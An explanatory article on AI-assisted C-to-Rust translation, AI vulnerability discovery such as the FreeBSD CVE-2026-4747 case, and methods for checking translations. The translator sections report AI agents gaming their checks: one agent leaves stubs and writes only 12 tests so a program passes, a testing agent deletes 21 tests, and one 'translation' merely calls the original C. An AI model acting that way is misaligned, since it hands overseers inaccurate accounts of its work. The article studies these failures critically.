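# AI code translation and vulnerability discovery as preventive cyber defence

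## Software flaws, memory safety and AI tools used for prevention

Preventive cyber defence means removing flaws from software before attackers exploit them. Until recently, skilled programmers did most of this work by hand, with some help from automatic testing tools. AI systems built on large language models now do parts of it. They translate programs from C, a language from the 1970s, into Rust, a newer language that rules out a class of memory errors. They also search existing code for flaws that people and older tools missed, and draft fixes. Attackers can use the same abilities to find flaws to exploit.

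A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not allow. An *exploit* is a program or specially built input that takes advantage of the flaw, and a *patch* is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Known vulnerabilities usually get a numbered entry, a CVE, in a shared public catalogue. The *maintainers* of an open-source project, whose code anyone may read, are responsible for accepting changes to it.

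### From a line of code to an installed fix

One flaw, CVE-2026-4747, went through all of these stages. It was in FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers and other machines, in code that checks the signature on certain messages arriving over a network. The code copied part of each message into a fixed amount of memory without first checking that it would fit. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, the AI company Anthropic's public record of the flaw, traces the mistake to 3 November 2008. It first shipped in FreeBSD 8.0 and remained in the operating system for more than 17 years.

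Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the flaw with the company's Claude model and reported it privately on 19 March 2026. FreeBSD acknowledged the report the same day. *rpcsec_gss* (markj, 2026) describes the small fix, a check that the copy will not overflow. Markj, a FreeBSD developer, wrote the fix on 24 March, a second developer reviewed it, and a third committed it to the project's code on 26 March. FreeBSD (2026) announced the flaw that day in a security advisory. Only machines that had loaded a particular optional module were at risk. The advisory offered no workaround, so administrators of those machines had to install the update and restart.

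Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. On 1 April, six days after the announcement, *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), a page on the vulnerability-tracking site vuln.today, recorded that exploit code was public. Administrators who had updated and restarted their machines by then were protected against that code, but those who had delayed were exposed to it.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when an attacker uses it; an *n-day* has a published fix that some users have not installed. Had someone attacked through the FreeBSD flaw before the fix was published on 26 March, it would have been a zero-day. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, lists several competing definitions of "zero-day", which depend on whether the vendor knew of the flaw, whether the public did, or whether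 a fix existed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day by the absence of a public patch, and by that definition Google's threat analysts counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025. For the owner of a machine, the exact definition matters less than the *exposure window*, the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw on that machine, which ends only when the fix is running.

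### Memory safety in one small program

The FreeBSD flaw was a failure of *memory safety*, the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. C offers no such guarantee and leaves the matter to the programmer's care. Dan Wallach, in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a talk given as a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, shows the danger with a toy password checker. The comments after the double slashes are additions:

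```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
  char buff[8];            // room for eight bytes
  int success = 0;         // 0 means "not admitted"

  strcpy(buff, argv[1]);   // copy what the user typed

  if(!strcmp(buff, "s3cr8tpw")) {   // is it the password?
    success = 1;
  }

  if(success) {            // anything except 0 counts as yes
    printf("Welcome!\n");
  }
}
```

The flaw is in `strcpy`, which copies the user's text byte by byte until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end, without checking how much room the destination has. If the user types twenty characters, the first eight fill `buff` and the rest spill into adjacent memory. If the compiler has put `success` there, the spill replaces its 0 with another value, and the program prints its welcome to someone who does not know the password. This is called a *buffer overflow*. NIST's *CVE-2026-4747*, the US government's catalogue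 entry for the FreeBSD flaw, lists that flaw as an overflow too.

Even the correct password overflows the buffer, because its eight characters and the end marker need nine bytes. If `success` is stored directly after the buffer, the ninth byte overwrites a zero with a zero and does no visible harm. A programmer who tried the right password and a few short wrong ones would conclude that the program works.

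Writing past the end of an array is an example of *undefined behaviour*, an operation that the C standard does not define, so any result is allowed. The program may let an attacker in, crash, or carry on as if nothing had happened, and the same source code may behave differently when built with different compilers. DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) attributes memory-safety flaws to undefined behaviour and to C's direct handling of memory. Direct handling also makes possible the *use after free*, in which a program releases a block of memory but keeps using its old address. By then the block may hold other data, which an attacker may have chosen.

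Wallach gave the C program to Google's Gemini model and asked for safe, idiomatic, simple Rust. The answer, with new comments and an import line that the slide leaves out, was this:

```rust
use std::env::args;

fn main() {
  // take the user's text, if there is any
  let password = if let Some(arg) = args().nth(1) {
    arg
  } else {
    return;   // otherwise stop
  };

  // compare it with the password
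  if password == "s3cr8tpw" {
    println!("Welcome!");
  }
}
```

A Rust string stores its own length and grows as needed, so Gemini's version has no eight-byte buffer to overrun. It also removes the `success` variable. Hall points out in an account of the talk that a cruder translator might have kept the dangerous copy and merely wrapped it in a block marked "unsafe". When the user types nothing, Gemini's version stops quietly, whereas the C program would probably crash. That looks like an improvement, but it means that a translator has to decide which of the old program's behaviours to keep. The password is still stored in plain text inside the program, where anyone who can read the file can find it.

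*Safe Rust* is the part of the language whose memory safety the compiler checks. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects any program that could use data after its owner has released it. If an array position is known only when the program runs, the program checks it then and stops if it is out of range. According to Wallach, moving all C and C++ code to safe Rust would end buffer overflows, uses after free and type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Programs could still crash, for example through the Rust counterpart of following an empty pointer. Wallach attributes a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare to that mistake.

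Some code has to do things the Rust compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library through a *foreign function interface*, which connects code in two languages. Programmers must mark this code, known as *unsafe Rust*, with the word `unsafe`, so reviewers know where to look. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of the Rust in Google's Android operating system is in unsafe blocks. Even so, this code included a buffer overflow in an image-handling library called CrabbyAVIF, which the Android team caught before any public release.

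### How much of the problem is memory safety

Memory-safety errors are usually said to account for about 70% of vulnerabilities, a figure that comes from the makers of particular products. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that they made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigns a CVE each year. Chromium's *Memory safety*, from the project behind the Chrome browser, found the same share among 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. Half of those memory errors were uses after free. The agreement between the two counts is decent evidence about very large C and C++ codebases, but not necessarily about other software.

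Many serious software flaws are not memory errors. MITRE, which maintains the standard list of software weakness types, ranks cross-site scripting first in its annual *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). This flaw in web pages lets an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser. The highest-ranked memory error, out-of-bounds writing, is fifth. The Stack reports 48,185 new CVEs in 2025. More than 8,000 of them, about one in six, were cross-site scripting flaws, which translating a program from C to Rust does not prevent.

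The figure is also out of date, partly because the companies that published it acted on it. CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages* reports a more recent share of 50% for Microsoft and a fall at Android from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep puts Android's share below 20% in 2025.

Of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in attacks in 2025, roughly 35% were memory errors. Attacks on business equipment often relied instead on command injection, which means slipping an instruction into a field meant for data. MITRE's list shows a similar pattern. Operating system command injection has 20 entries in the US catalogue of vulnerabilities with known attacks, compared with 14 for use after free, a memory error, and 7 for cross-site scripting. The 70% figure therefore seems to describe a big C or C++ product whose owner has not yet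 changed its approach to memory safety. For other products, memory errors seem to be a large part of the problem, but often less than half.

### Looking for flaws by fuzzing

Before AI, the main automatic method for finding memory errors in existing code was *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. An engineer writes a *fuzz target*, a small piece of code that feeds inputs to one part of the program, such as the part that opens image files. The fuzzer then generates millions of inputs, and companion tools called sanitizers turn silent memory errors into visible crashes. Wallach's password checker would fail such a test almost at once, since any input of eight characters or more overflows the buffer. Google (2024) credits OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, with helping to find and fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities in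 850 projects. But a fuzzer can't find errors in code that its inputs never reach, and somebody has to sort through the crashes, which Microsoft likened to haystacks. *Software Memory Safety* (2023), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how attackers also use fuzzing to find an input that crashes a program, then study the code to learn what a more carefully made input could do.

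### Preventing attacks and responding to them

*Response* begins once an attack is under way or has succeeded. Defenders detect the intruder, shut off access, repair the damage and rush out a fix. *Prevention* removes the flaw before an attack. The FreeBSD patch was prevention for every administrator who installed it in time, so the slow work of distributing and installing fixes is as much a part of prevention as discovering the flaws.

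Defenders can remove flaws one at a time, as FreeBSD did, or switch to a programming language that prevents a given kind of mistake. US agencies have pressed for the switch for years. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and other bodies, argues that it would spare customers much of what they now spend on installing patches and handling incidents. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive remedy for memory-related vulnerabilities. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was arguing for eliminating recurring weaknesses in general, with the burden moving from defenders to software makers.

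Chromium's developers came to a similar view from experience. They had long contained bugs by running parts of the browser in sandboxes, which limit what a successful attacker can reach. Each sandbox uses memory and processing time, a particular problem on phones, and the developers concluded that they were near the limit of how many they could use. Removing bugs at the source had become a less resource-intensive way to stay ahead of attackers. Searching for individual flaws is still useful, because nobody can replace the world's C code quickly and attackers can study it in the meantime.

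### Bounded services

AI tools can help with both kinds of removal. The relevant ones here are *bounded services*, which have a defined task, limited inputs and permissions, and an output that a person or another program checks before it takes effect. A chatbot with unrestricted access to a company's network and instructions to make it secure would meet no part of that definition. The three kinds of tool in the table can meet it if their operators set them up this way.

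| | Translator | Finder | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rewrite a given C program in safe Rust | Search a given program for vulnerabilities | Correct one confirmed flaw |
| Inputs | The C code and its tests | The code and a copy to run | The code, the report and an input that triggers the flaw |
| Permissions | Compile and test in isolation | Run the copy, cut off from other systems | Edit a private copy |
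| Output | Rust code | A finding, ideally with a triggering input | A proposed patch |
| Check | Comparison with the original, then review | Someone reproduces the flaw | Tests, then a maintainer's review |

DARPA's *TRACTOR* research programme aims to develop translators that automatically convert old C code into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write. Finders include Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities, and the language models that write fuzz targets for OSS-Fuzz. Patchers draft repairs for the vulnerabilities that finders identify. The last row of the table matters most because the output of all three is uneven. When DARPA announced TRACTOR in 2024, Wallach described chatbot translations of C as "often very good, but not always". Models have improved much since then, but a maintainer still needs evidence that each translation or patch is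 good.

Maintainers take time to check patches, while attackers need no such approval. Charrier and colleagues expected that during 2026 AI would help attackers find flaws and build exploits faster, and that defenders' agents would find flaws and help patch them before anyone exploited them. In the FreeBSD case, the fix came a week after the report, and exploit code became public six days later. AI had shortened the search for a flaw that people had overlooked since 2008, but maintainers still had to review the fix and each administrator had to install it. Defenders' success depends on whether bounded tools can also shorten these steps, and do so faster than attackers speed up their own work.

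## How AI systems translate C into safe Rust

### Translation by fixed rules

Automatic translation from C to Rust predates the language models that now do most of it. Immunant and Galois developed C2Rust, a free tool that uses fixed rules to replace each C construct with its nearest Rust equivalent. According to its documentation, the tool's main goal is to preserve functionality, and its output is unsafe Rust that closely mirrors the original C.

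Wallach illustrates this with a program that greets its user by name:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
  printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1]);
}
```

C2Rust turns these three lines into about 35. The result still calls C's own `printf`, and it fetches the name, `argv[1]` in the C program, like this:

```rust
*argv.offset(1 as libc::c_int as isize)
```

Here `argv` is a *raw pointer*, a bare memory address like a pointer in C. The compiler does not check that the address is valid, so reading through it counts as unsafe. If the user gives no name, the Rust version passes the same missing value to `printf` as the C version does. Wallach calls this "bug-for-bug compatible". Wallach also gives a much shorter hand-written alternative, slightly adapted here so that it compiles:

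```rust
fn main() {
  // use an empty name if the user typed none
  let name = std::env::args().nth(1).unwrap_or_default();
  println!("Hello, {name}");
}
```

This version has no raw pointers, and if the user types nothing it prints a greeting without a name.

C2Rust's output is no safer than the original C, though it gives programmers a Rust program to improve. The tool also sometimes fails to produce a working program. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, ran it on six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, such as JavaScript. After some manual repairs, four of the translations passed all their tests and a fifth passed 184 of 187. The sixth failed all 154 of its tests because C2Rust mishandled structures that end in a variable-length array. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on a newer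 translator, reports that C2Rust produced Rust for 21 of 24 programs, but only 15 of the translations compiled and only 5 passed their tests.

*ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes several rule-based tools that try to make C2Rust's output safer. One of them, Crown, works out which pointers own the memory they refer to and gives them a safe type. On the largest of the six interpreters, Crown reduced raw pointer declarations from 7,701 to 5,608, although Wang and colleagues had to switch off part of its analysis to run it. Such tools handle only patterns their designers anticipated. Replacing a loop that steps through memory addresses with one over the items in a list, for instance, requires some understanding of what the code is for.

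### What a translator has to infer

The first line of a Rust function, its *signature*, contains information that C leaves out. Consider a C function with this declaration:

```c
void add_entry(struct table *t, char *name, int *values);
```

A C function's declaration may show that it receives the address of a name, but not who owns the memory there. The function might only read the name, or it might keep the address and free the memory later. Rust uses `&str` for text that a function borrows and `String` for text that it takes ownership of. To choose between them, a translator has to look at the function's code and often at its callers.

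A wrong choice about ownership can cause the memory errors that translation is meant to remove. This can happen when translated and untranslated functions share data. If a Rust function takes ownership of a string, Rust frees the string's memory when the function ends. If C code later uses the old address, the result is a use-after-free error. Sim and colleagues, who describe this danger, therefore instruct the model to copy shared data and never take ownership of it.

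The length of `values` is also missing, so `values` could point to one number or a thousand. Most C programs keep the count in another variable, but the language doesn't link that variable to the pointer. A Rust *slice*, such as `&[i32]`, carries its own length. When the model in Sim and colleagues' system cannot find the count for an array in a data structure, it has to assume a cautious fixed limit and leave a comment for the code's reviewer.

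A *void pointer*, `void *` in C, is an address that doesn't specify the type of data stored there. Programmers use void pointers to write general-purpose code, such as a list that can hold any type of data. Before using the data, the program converts the pointer to a specific type, and that conversion may be in a different file from the pointer's declaration.

A model can also replace a standard C function with a Rust function that behaves differently. *ORBIT* describes a program that raises numbers to a power. C does this calculation with 64-bit numbers, even when the program supplies 32-bit ones. The model chose a Rust function that works in 32 bits, so some results differed slightly. In another program, the original C function stops writing at the first zero byte, but the Rust function the model chose writes everything.

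Language models can often infer these facts from names and usage, but sometimes get them wrong. In *Translating C to Rust*, a talk for Immunant, Larson (2025) argues for combining the models with program analysis, which scales poorly on its own, and for testing their output.

### TRACTOR's teams and tests

The six teams in DARPA's TRACTOR programme started work in June 2025. According to Wallach, their approaches range from those centred on machine learning to those centred on programming-language research. Intel's team uses a language model for all of the translation, with ordinary software controlling the procedure. Galois and Immunant, with the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania, combine models with rules. A third team comes from four universities, led by Wisconsin–Madison. Barrett-Wilt reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that this team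 received $5 million to combine language models with formal methods, aiming to certify mathematically that a translation is correct.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates all six. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's two batteries of test programs. Battery 01 contains mostly programs that fit Rust's rules easily, with no void pointers or memory requested at run time. Battery 02 adds both, along with data that several parts of a program can change. A few of its programs come from the Underhanded C Contest, for which people write code whose real behaviour is hard to see.

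The laboratory has also released three larger "milestone" projects: a library that generates Perlin noise, a kind of random pattern; the cryptographic library SPHINCS+; and a heavily modified version of libgit2, which implements the version-control system Git and has around 100,000 lines.

A translator receives the C code and its build files, but not the test inputs or expected outputs. The laboratory then checks whether the Rust program produces the same output as the C program. If the compiled C program consistently produces a certain output, the translation should produce it too, even where the C standard leaves the result undefined. But the automatic scoring skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour, and the evaluators assess those informally, so the pass rates exclude the inputs that would interest an attacker most.

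The evaluators also measure speed, resemblance to ordinary Rust and the number of operations that need unsafe code. They still have to read the code themselves. In at least one case, a team's translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that should have called it but instead did all the work itself.

In early 2026 Wallach thought it was too soon to call any team a winner or a loser. *ORBIT* quotes newer figures from the programme's first evaluation report. The teams' pass rates on Battery 01 averaged 82.2% and ranged from 48.0% to 98.7%. Four of the six teams failed on a short program involving integer underflow, in which a number drops below the smallest value its type can hold.

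These scores are much higher than earlier ones on *CRUST-Bench*, a different collection of 100 C projects. In 2025 the best model solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% when it could see compiler errors and failed tests. A year later ORBIT correctly translated 22 of 24 CRUST-Bench projects, most of them over 1,000 lines long, and left almost no unsafe code.

Better models are only part of the explanation. CRUST-Bench's own repair procedure, running on the open model Qwen3-Coder, solved 6 of the same 24. One version of ORBIT solved 22, using Qwen3-Coder for the translation and a stronger model only to plan the structure of the Rust program.

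*ORBIT* also describes an agent that was given a whole program to translate in a single request. The program was a text pattern matcher with about 1,200 lines of C. The translation left out seven functions, and six more were *stubs*, placeholders that do not do the real work. The Rust program still compiled, and it passed its tests because the agent had written only 12, while the original had about 450.

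### IDEAS: one symbol at a time

Intel's translator, IDEAS, splits the work into much smaller requests. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe the procedure, which comes down to six steps:

1. Ordinary software analyses the program and lists its *symbols*: functions, data structures and global variables. It arranges them so that each one comes after those it depends on. Symbols that depend on each other in a circle form a group.
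2. For each symbol, IDEAS gathers the code that the model will need. This includes the Rust translations so far, with full code for functions one call away and only signatures for the rest. It also includes C code that uses the symbol, since this may show what a pointer refers to.
3. IDEAS sends the model a request to translate that symbol or group. The model does not decide what to translate or where to put the result, and it cannot run any code.
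4. The compiler checks the answer. Every module starts with the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, so any unsafe block causes an error. IDEAS retries up to a set limit, and if every attempt fails it stops and outputs the translation so far.
5. The model fills in a wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust code through the foreign function interface. A separate tool has already generated the wrapper's signature, and IDEAS rejects any answer that changes even one byte of it.
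6. The wrapper replaces the original C function, which gives a working program that is partly C and partly Rust. IDEAS runs the available tests on it. If one fails, IDEAS translates the symbol again from scratch. Otherwise it moves on to the next.

The wrappers usually need unsafe code, so IDEAS keeps them separate from the translated code. It can remove them at the end, which makes the whole program safe Rust, but C programs can then no longer call it the way they called the original.

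Mistakes in data structures are especially harmful because IDEAS translates these first and the rest of the code builds on them. An error may appear only hundreds of functions later. The model therefore also writes code that converts each structure from C to Rust and back, and a test to check that no data is lost. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model could get around this check by writing a test that always passes.

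Their example of a void pointer comes from a C library for growable arrays and hash tables. A structure at the start of each array has a field called `hash_table`, and its declaration does not specify what the pointer refers to. The answer is in a function that searches the table (comments added):

```c
void *hash_table;                  // in the structure

stbds_hash_index *table =          // in the search function
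    (stbds_hash_index *)header->hash_table;
```

The second statement treats the pointer as the address of a `stbds_hash_index`, another structure in the library. A large program might have hundreds of functions that use a given structure, too many to include in one request. IDEAS ranks them by difficulty, and a function that involves a void pointer comes ahead of one with any number of ordinary pointers. The search function therefore goes into the request, along with the Rust version of `stbds_hash_index`, which IDEAS has already translated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model then gave the field a definite type:

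```rust
pub hash_table: Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>,
```

`Box` means that the array owns the table, so Rust frees the table's memory along with the array's. `Option` means that the table may be absent, and the compiler requires the program to handle that case before using the table. The C declaration alone does not determine this type, but with more context the model produced it in all ten attempts.

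Arvinte and Cornelius ran IDEAS on the 80 projects of Battery 02, which have 150 to 3,000 lines each. They counted a project as solved only if it passed all its tests. With GPT-5.4, IDEAS solved 63 projects without feedback from tests and 70 with it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it solved 73 without feedback and 75 with it. The choice of model made more difference than the feedback did. Experts wrote the tests used for feedback, but tests written by another AI model worked equally well.

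These are good results on difficult C features, but the programs are small. Some projects have only one test, and the tests cover only behaviour that the C standard defines. Arvinte and Cornelius do not mention a separate set of tests for the final scoring, so some of the gain from feedback may come from fitting the translation to the tests.

### A program of 112,000 lines

Intel also tried IDEAS on a much larger program, a command-line version of Git that comes with the original libgit2. The team left out the existing tests and used only the compiler to check the model's work, because they wanted to find out how hard it would be for a developer to repair the result.

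Claude Opus 4.6 translated a C program of about 112,000 lines into about 116,000 lines of Rust. The program had about 4,600 symbols, including 133 with circular dependencies that the model had to translate together. The model never needed more than five attempts in a row to produce code that compiled. The finished Rust program also compiled and contained no unsafe blocks.

It did not work properly, though. The command `git help` ran correctly, but others crashed at once, including `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file. The crashes were controlled stops, which Rust makes when a program reaches a state it cannot handle.

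The repair took about eight hours of human work over four sessions, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and cost about $6.50 in model use. One fault was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there, so the comparison always came out false. Correcting it took one line. Several file-handling functions were only stubs, and part of the code that stores Git's data was missing.

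Both kinds of fault are legal in safe Rust. Banning unsafe code guarantees that a program will not corrupt memory, but a function that does nothing also meets that requirement. Arvinte and Cornelius consider such stubs an unsolved problem wherever a translator does not have a test for each function.

After the repair, the program ran the official benchmark script without crashing, and its `git blame` command gave exactly the right output on Git's own source code. The team did not report running libgit2's test suite or checking the output of the other commands in the same way. The experiment shows that a developer can get a large translation running in about a day, but it is much weaker evidence that the translation could replace the original.

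### Starting from unsafe Rust

CRISP, from Galois, and ENCRUST, from Sim and colleagues, start from a Rust program that already works, so that it can be tested at every stage. Reboot, from Wang and colleagues, starts instead from a much smaller version of the C program. The table compares all three systems with IDEAS.

| System | Size of programs | Success on tests | Unsafe code left | Human help |
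|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS, Battery 02 | 80 projects, 150–3,000 lines | Up to 75 passed every test | None, apart from wrappers | Experts wrote the tests |
| IDEAS, Git program | About 112,000 lines | After repair, one command checked for exact output | None | About 8 hours of repair |
| CRISP | No figures given | No figures given | No figures given | No figures given |
| ENCRUST | 15 programs, 197,706 lines in total | All passed every test | 62% of C2Rust's unsafe lines | Authors wrote test programs for 8 libraries |
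| Reboot | 6 interpreters, 6,332–23,271 lines | All provided tests; 62–92% of unseen tests | None | 1–11 interventions of about 5 minutes |

CRISP first translates C into unsafe Rust using C2Rust or a similar tool, Hayroll. A language model then rewrites the Rust to make it safer. According to its documentation, *Tractor Crisp*, CRISP accepts a change only if the program still builds and passes its tests. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* adds that program analysis guides the model's rewriting and a companion tool, CLEAR, compares the behaviour of the C and Rust programs. It is hard to judge how well this works without results, but ENCRUST has a similar design and published results.

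ENCRUST also begins with C2Rust, then works through the program one function at a time. The model splits each function into a safe inner part, which contains the function's logic, and a wrapper that accepts the old raw pointers, so the rest of the program can call the function as before. ENCRUST compiles the whole program and runs all the tests after each change. If five attempts fail, it restores the unsafe version and moves on. Later it removes the wrappers where it can, and an AI agent works on problems that involve several files, such as global variables.

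This caution explains why all 15 programs ENCRUST translated passed every test, and why the number of unsafe lines fell by only 37.8% overall and by a quarter in the largest program, the image optimiser optipng. IDEAS stops when it cannot find a safe translation, whereas ENCRUST keeps the unsafe code and continues. ENCRUST's approach may be better for an owner who needs a working program throughout, although it leaves most of the unsafe code in place.

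ENCRUST's translations passed every test, but the tests exercised only 945 of the programs' 2,366 functions, or 40%. ENCRUST used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably remove more of the unsafe code.

### Starting from a smaller program

Reboot translates interpreters, which are attractive targets for attackers because they often run untrusted code. Interpreters are hard to translate one function at a time because the code for a single language feature may be spread across the program. In mujs, a JavaScript interpreter of about 17,000 lines, support for regular expressions takes up one file of about 1,300 lines and parts of several others.

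Reboot therefore starts by removing features from the C program. With mujs, it removes a few at a time until the interpreter can do little more than print text. AI agents translate this small version into Rust and then restore the features in stages. Every stage produces a complete program that can be tested, and the agents can reorganise the code to suit Rust.

Separate agents translate, run the tests and review the code, and a manager agent decides what to do next. An ordinary program enforces the order of work so that the manager cannot, for example, skip the review. All the agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost about $460 to $1,780.

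The agents ask for help when they get stuck, which happened 125 times across the six interpreters. Another agent handled 96 of these requests and passed the other 29 to a person, who gave advice in plain English and wrote no code. Some of the advice was about misbehaviour, as when the testing agent deleted 21 tests that it should have updated.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the translations were more secure. They put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it, and tried the original attacks on the result. Fourteen vulnerabilities had disappeared. Four no longer corrupted memory but could still make the program fail in another way. The last two, in which the program calls itself too many times and runs out of memory, were still there. On a typical test, five of the six Rust interpreters took 28% to 51% longer than the C versions.

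The translations passed every provided test but were less reliable on a second set, which Wang and colleagues had written and the agents never saw. The best translation passed 92% of these hidden tests and the worst 62%. The worst was of pocketpy, which runs a version of Python and was the largest of the six programs, though its hidden tests also covered less of its code than the other programs' tests did of theirs.

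Removing features first made a clear difference. When Wang and colleagues had the agents translate pocketpy without removing any, the translating agent's supposed Rust version at first just called the original C program. Another agent caught this. In a second attempt, the manager told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

The agents did translate mujs whole, and both that version and the one Reboot built up feature by feature passed all 187 of the provided tests. Wang and colleagues then ran both versions on the 9,853 tests from an official JavaScript test set that the C program passes. Reboot's version passed 84% of them, and the version translated whole passed 36%. The 187 original tests did not reveal this difference, and *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) examines how far the same is true of other published translators.

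## How a translation is checked against the original program

The Rust compiler does not compare a translation with the original C program, which is why Intel's Git translation could compile and still not work. Muhammad Hassnain of the University of California, Davis, examines many such translations in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*. One of the shortest calculates hexagonal numbers, which count the dots in a set of nested hexagons: 1, 6, 15, 28 and so on. Here are the original C and the translation, lightly tidied and with new comments:

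```c
int f_gold(int n) {
  return n * (2 * n - 1);
}
```

```rust
fn f_gold(n: i32) -> i32 {
  let mut result = 0;
  for i in 1..=n {          // for each i from 1 to n
    result += i * 2 - 1;    // add the i-th odd number
  }
  result
}
```

For n = 3, the C function returns 3 × 5 = 15. The Rust function adds 1 + 3 + 5 and returns 9. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so the translation computes a different formula. It gives the right answer for 0 and 1 but the wrong answer for every larger n.

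### What counts as the same behaviour

*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for C to Rust Translation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) defines a correct translation as one with the same external behaviour as the C program on every valid input. External behaviour includes output, error messages and changes to files. An input is valid if it does not make the C program violate memory safety. On other inputs the translation should behave differently, because its purpose is to prevent those violations.

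Hassnain excludes every input that triggers undefined behaviour, including kinds that do not involve memory, such as signed integer overflow in C. With 32-bit integers, the hexagonal function's result becomes too large to store at n = 32,769, and from that point on any answer from the Rust version is acceptable. Hassnain also ignores inputs that the original program's name, comments or documentation rule out. For n = −1 the C function returns 3 and the Rust function returns 0, but this difference does not count because hexagonal numbers start from zero or one.

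Bugs whose results C does define are harder to deal with. One translation in Hassnain's study happened to correct a mistake in the original library, but Hassnain counted the difference as a defect because the C program was the standard of comparison. Preserving a mistake or an oddity can matter because other programs can come to depend on it. For example, the usual C functions for reading a whole number accept "3.14" and read it as 3, whereas Rust's usual function rejects it. Even if the stricter behaviour seems better, it can break a script that has always sent "3.14".

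A sensible rule is to keep the old behaviour unless someone decides to change it, and to record each exception. Runtime Verification, a company that rewrote some of the Linux kernel's parsing code in Rust, marked and documented every place where the new code behaves differently from the C. A reviewer can then judge each difference separately.

### Comparing results on particular inputs

The simplest equivalence check runs the C program's existing tests on the translation. Each test consists of an input and an expected result, and a pass shows that the translation handles that case correctly. The check misses mistakes in anything the tests do not exercise. The translator His2Trans, for example, translated a function that should add a given number of characters to a piece of text. The Rust version ignores the number and adds everything it receives. His2Trans accepted the translation after running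 14 tests of its own on the library, none of which used this function. The library's original test for the function fails on the Rust code.

A fault can also go unnoticed even when a test runs the faulty code. In a program that calculates poker odds, the translator SACTOR left a stub that returns "true" for every card. The test printed a failure message but ended with an exit code that signals success, and SACTOR checked only the exit code.

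*Differential testing* runs the C and Rust programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The C program supplies the expected results, so a fuzzer can generate millions of test inputs. A pass shows that the compared outputs matched on all of those inputs.

Testing a translation on a million inputs can still miss an obvious case. Another translator, Syzygy, produced a Rust version of the compression program Zopfli that its developers said had passed a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. When Hassnain gave it an empty input, it wrote nothing, whereas the original C program writes a short closing block. A third system, RustMap, translated the compression program bzip2 and ran the compressed files through a recovery tool before checking them. The tool hid the 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, which cause ordinary bzip2 to reject it.

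Differential testing can work well when the inputs are varied and the comparison is complete. For example, the translator FLOURINE was given a C function that packs four bytes into one large number. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C function returns 775,475,992, but one Rust translation added the bytes and returned 337. FLOURINE's fuzzer caught the mistake and rejected the code. The developers then released the rejected version by accident, as they did with 19 other files.

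### Reasoning about many inputs at once

*Symbolic execution* runs a program with an unknown value in place of a particular number. For the C function above, it produces the formula n(2n − 1). The Rust loop runs a different number of times for each n, so the tool follows each number of repetitions as a separate path. For each path, a solver, a program for logic and arithmetic problems, then looks for a value of n that makes the C and Rust versions return different results. On the path where the loop runs twice, it would find that the C function returns 6 and the Rust version returns 4.

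If symbolic execution finds no difference between the original program and its translation, that result covers every input that follows the paths explored, including rare values that a fuzzer would be unlikely to generate. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses this method because language models often introduce subtle bugs that ordinary tests and fuzzing can miss. But loops and branches multiply the number of paths, so the tool often has to stop before following them all.

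Symbolic execution can also miss differences in behaviour that the check leaves out. RustAssure examines one function at a time and replaces some calls to other functions with placeholders. One of its translations is of a library that reads comma-separated data. With a certain option on, the C version distinguishes an empty field (`a,,b`) from an empty pair of quotation marks (`a,"",b`), but the Rust version does not. The library reports each field through the kind of call that RustAssure replaces, so the check could not have detected the difference.

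*Bounded model checking* converts a program into a logical formula that covers every run up to a fixed limit, such as ten passes through each loop. The user supplies the original program, its translation, a range of inputs and an *assertion*, a statement that the two results are equal. A solver either finds an input that makes the assertion false or proves that no input within the limits does. Even with such a proof, the programs may still differ beyond those limits.

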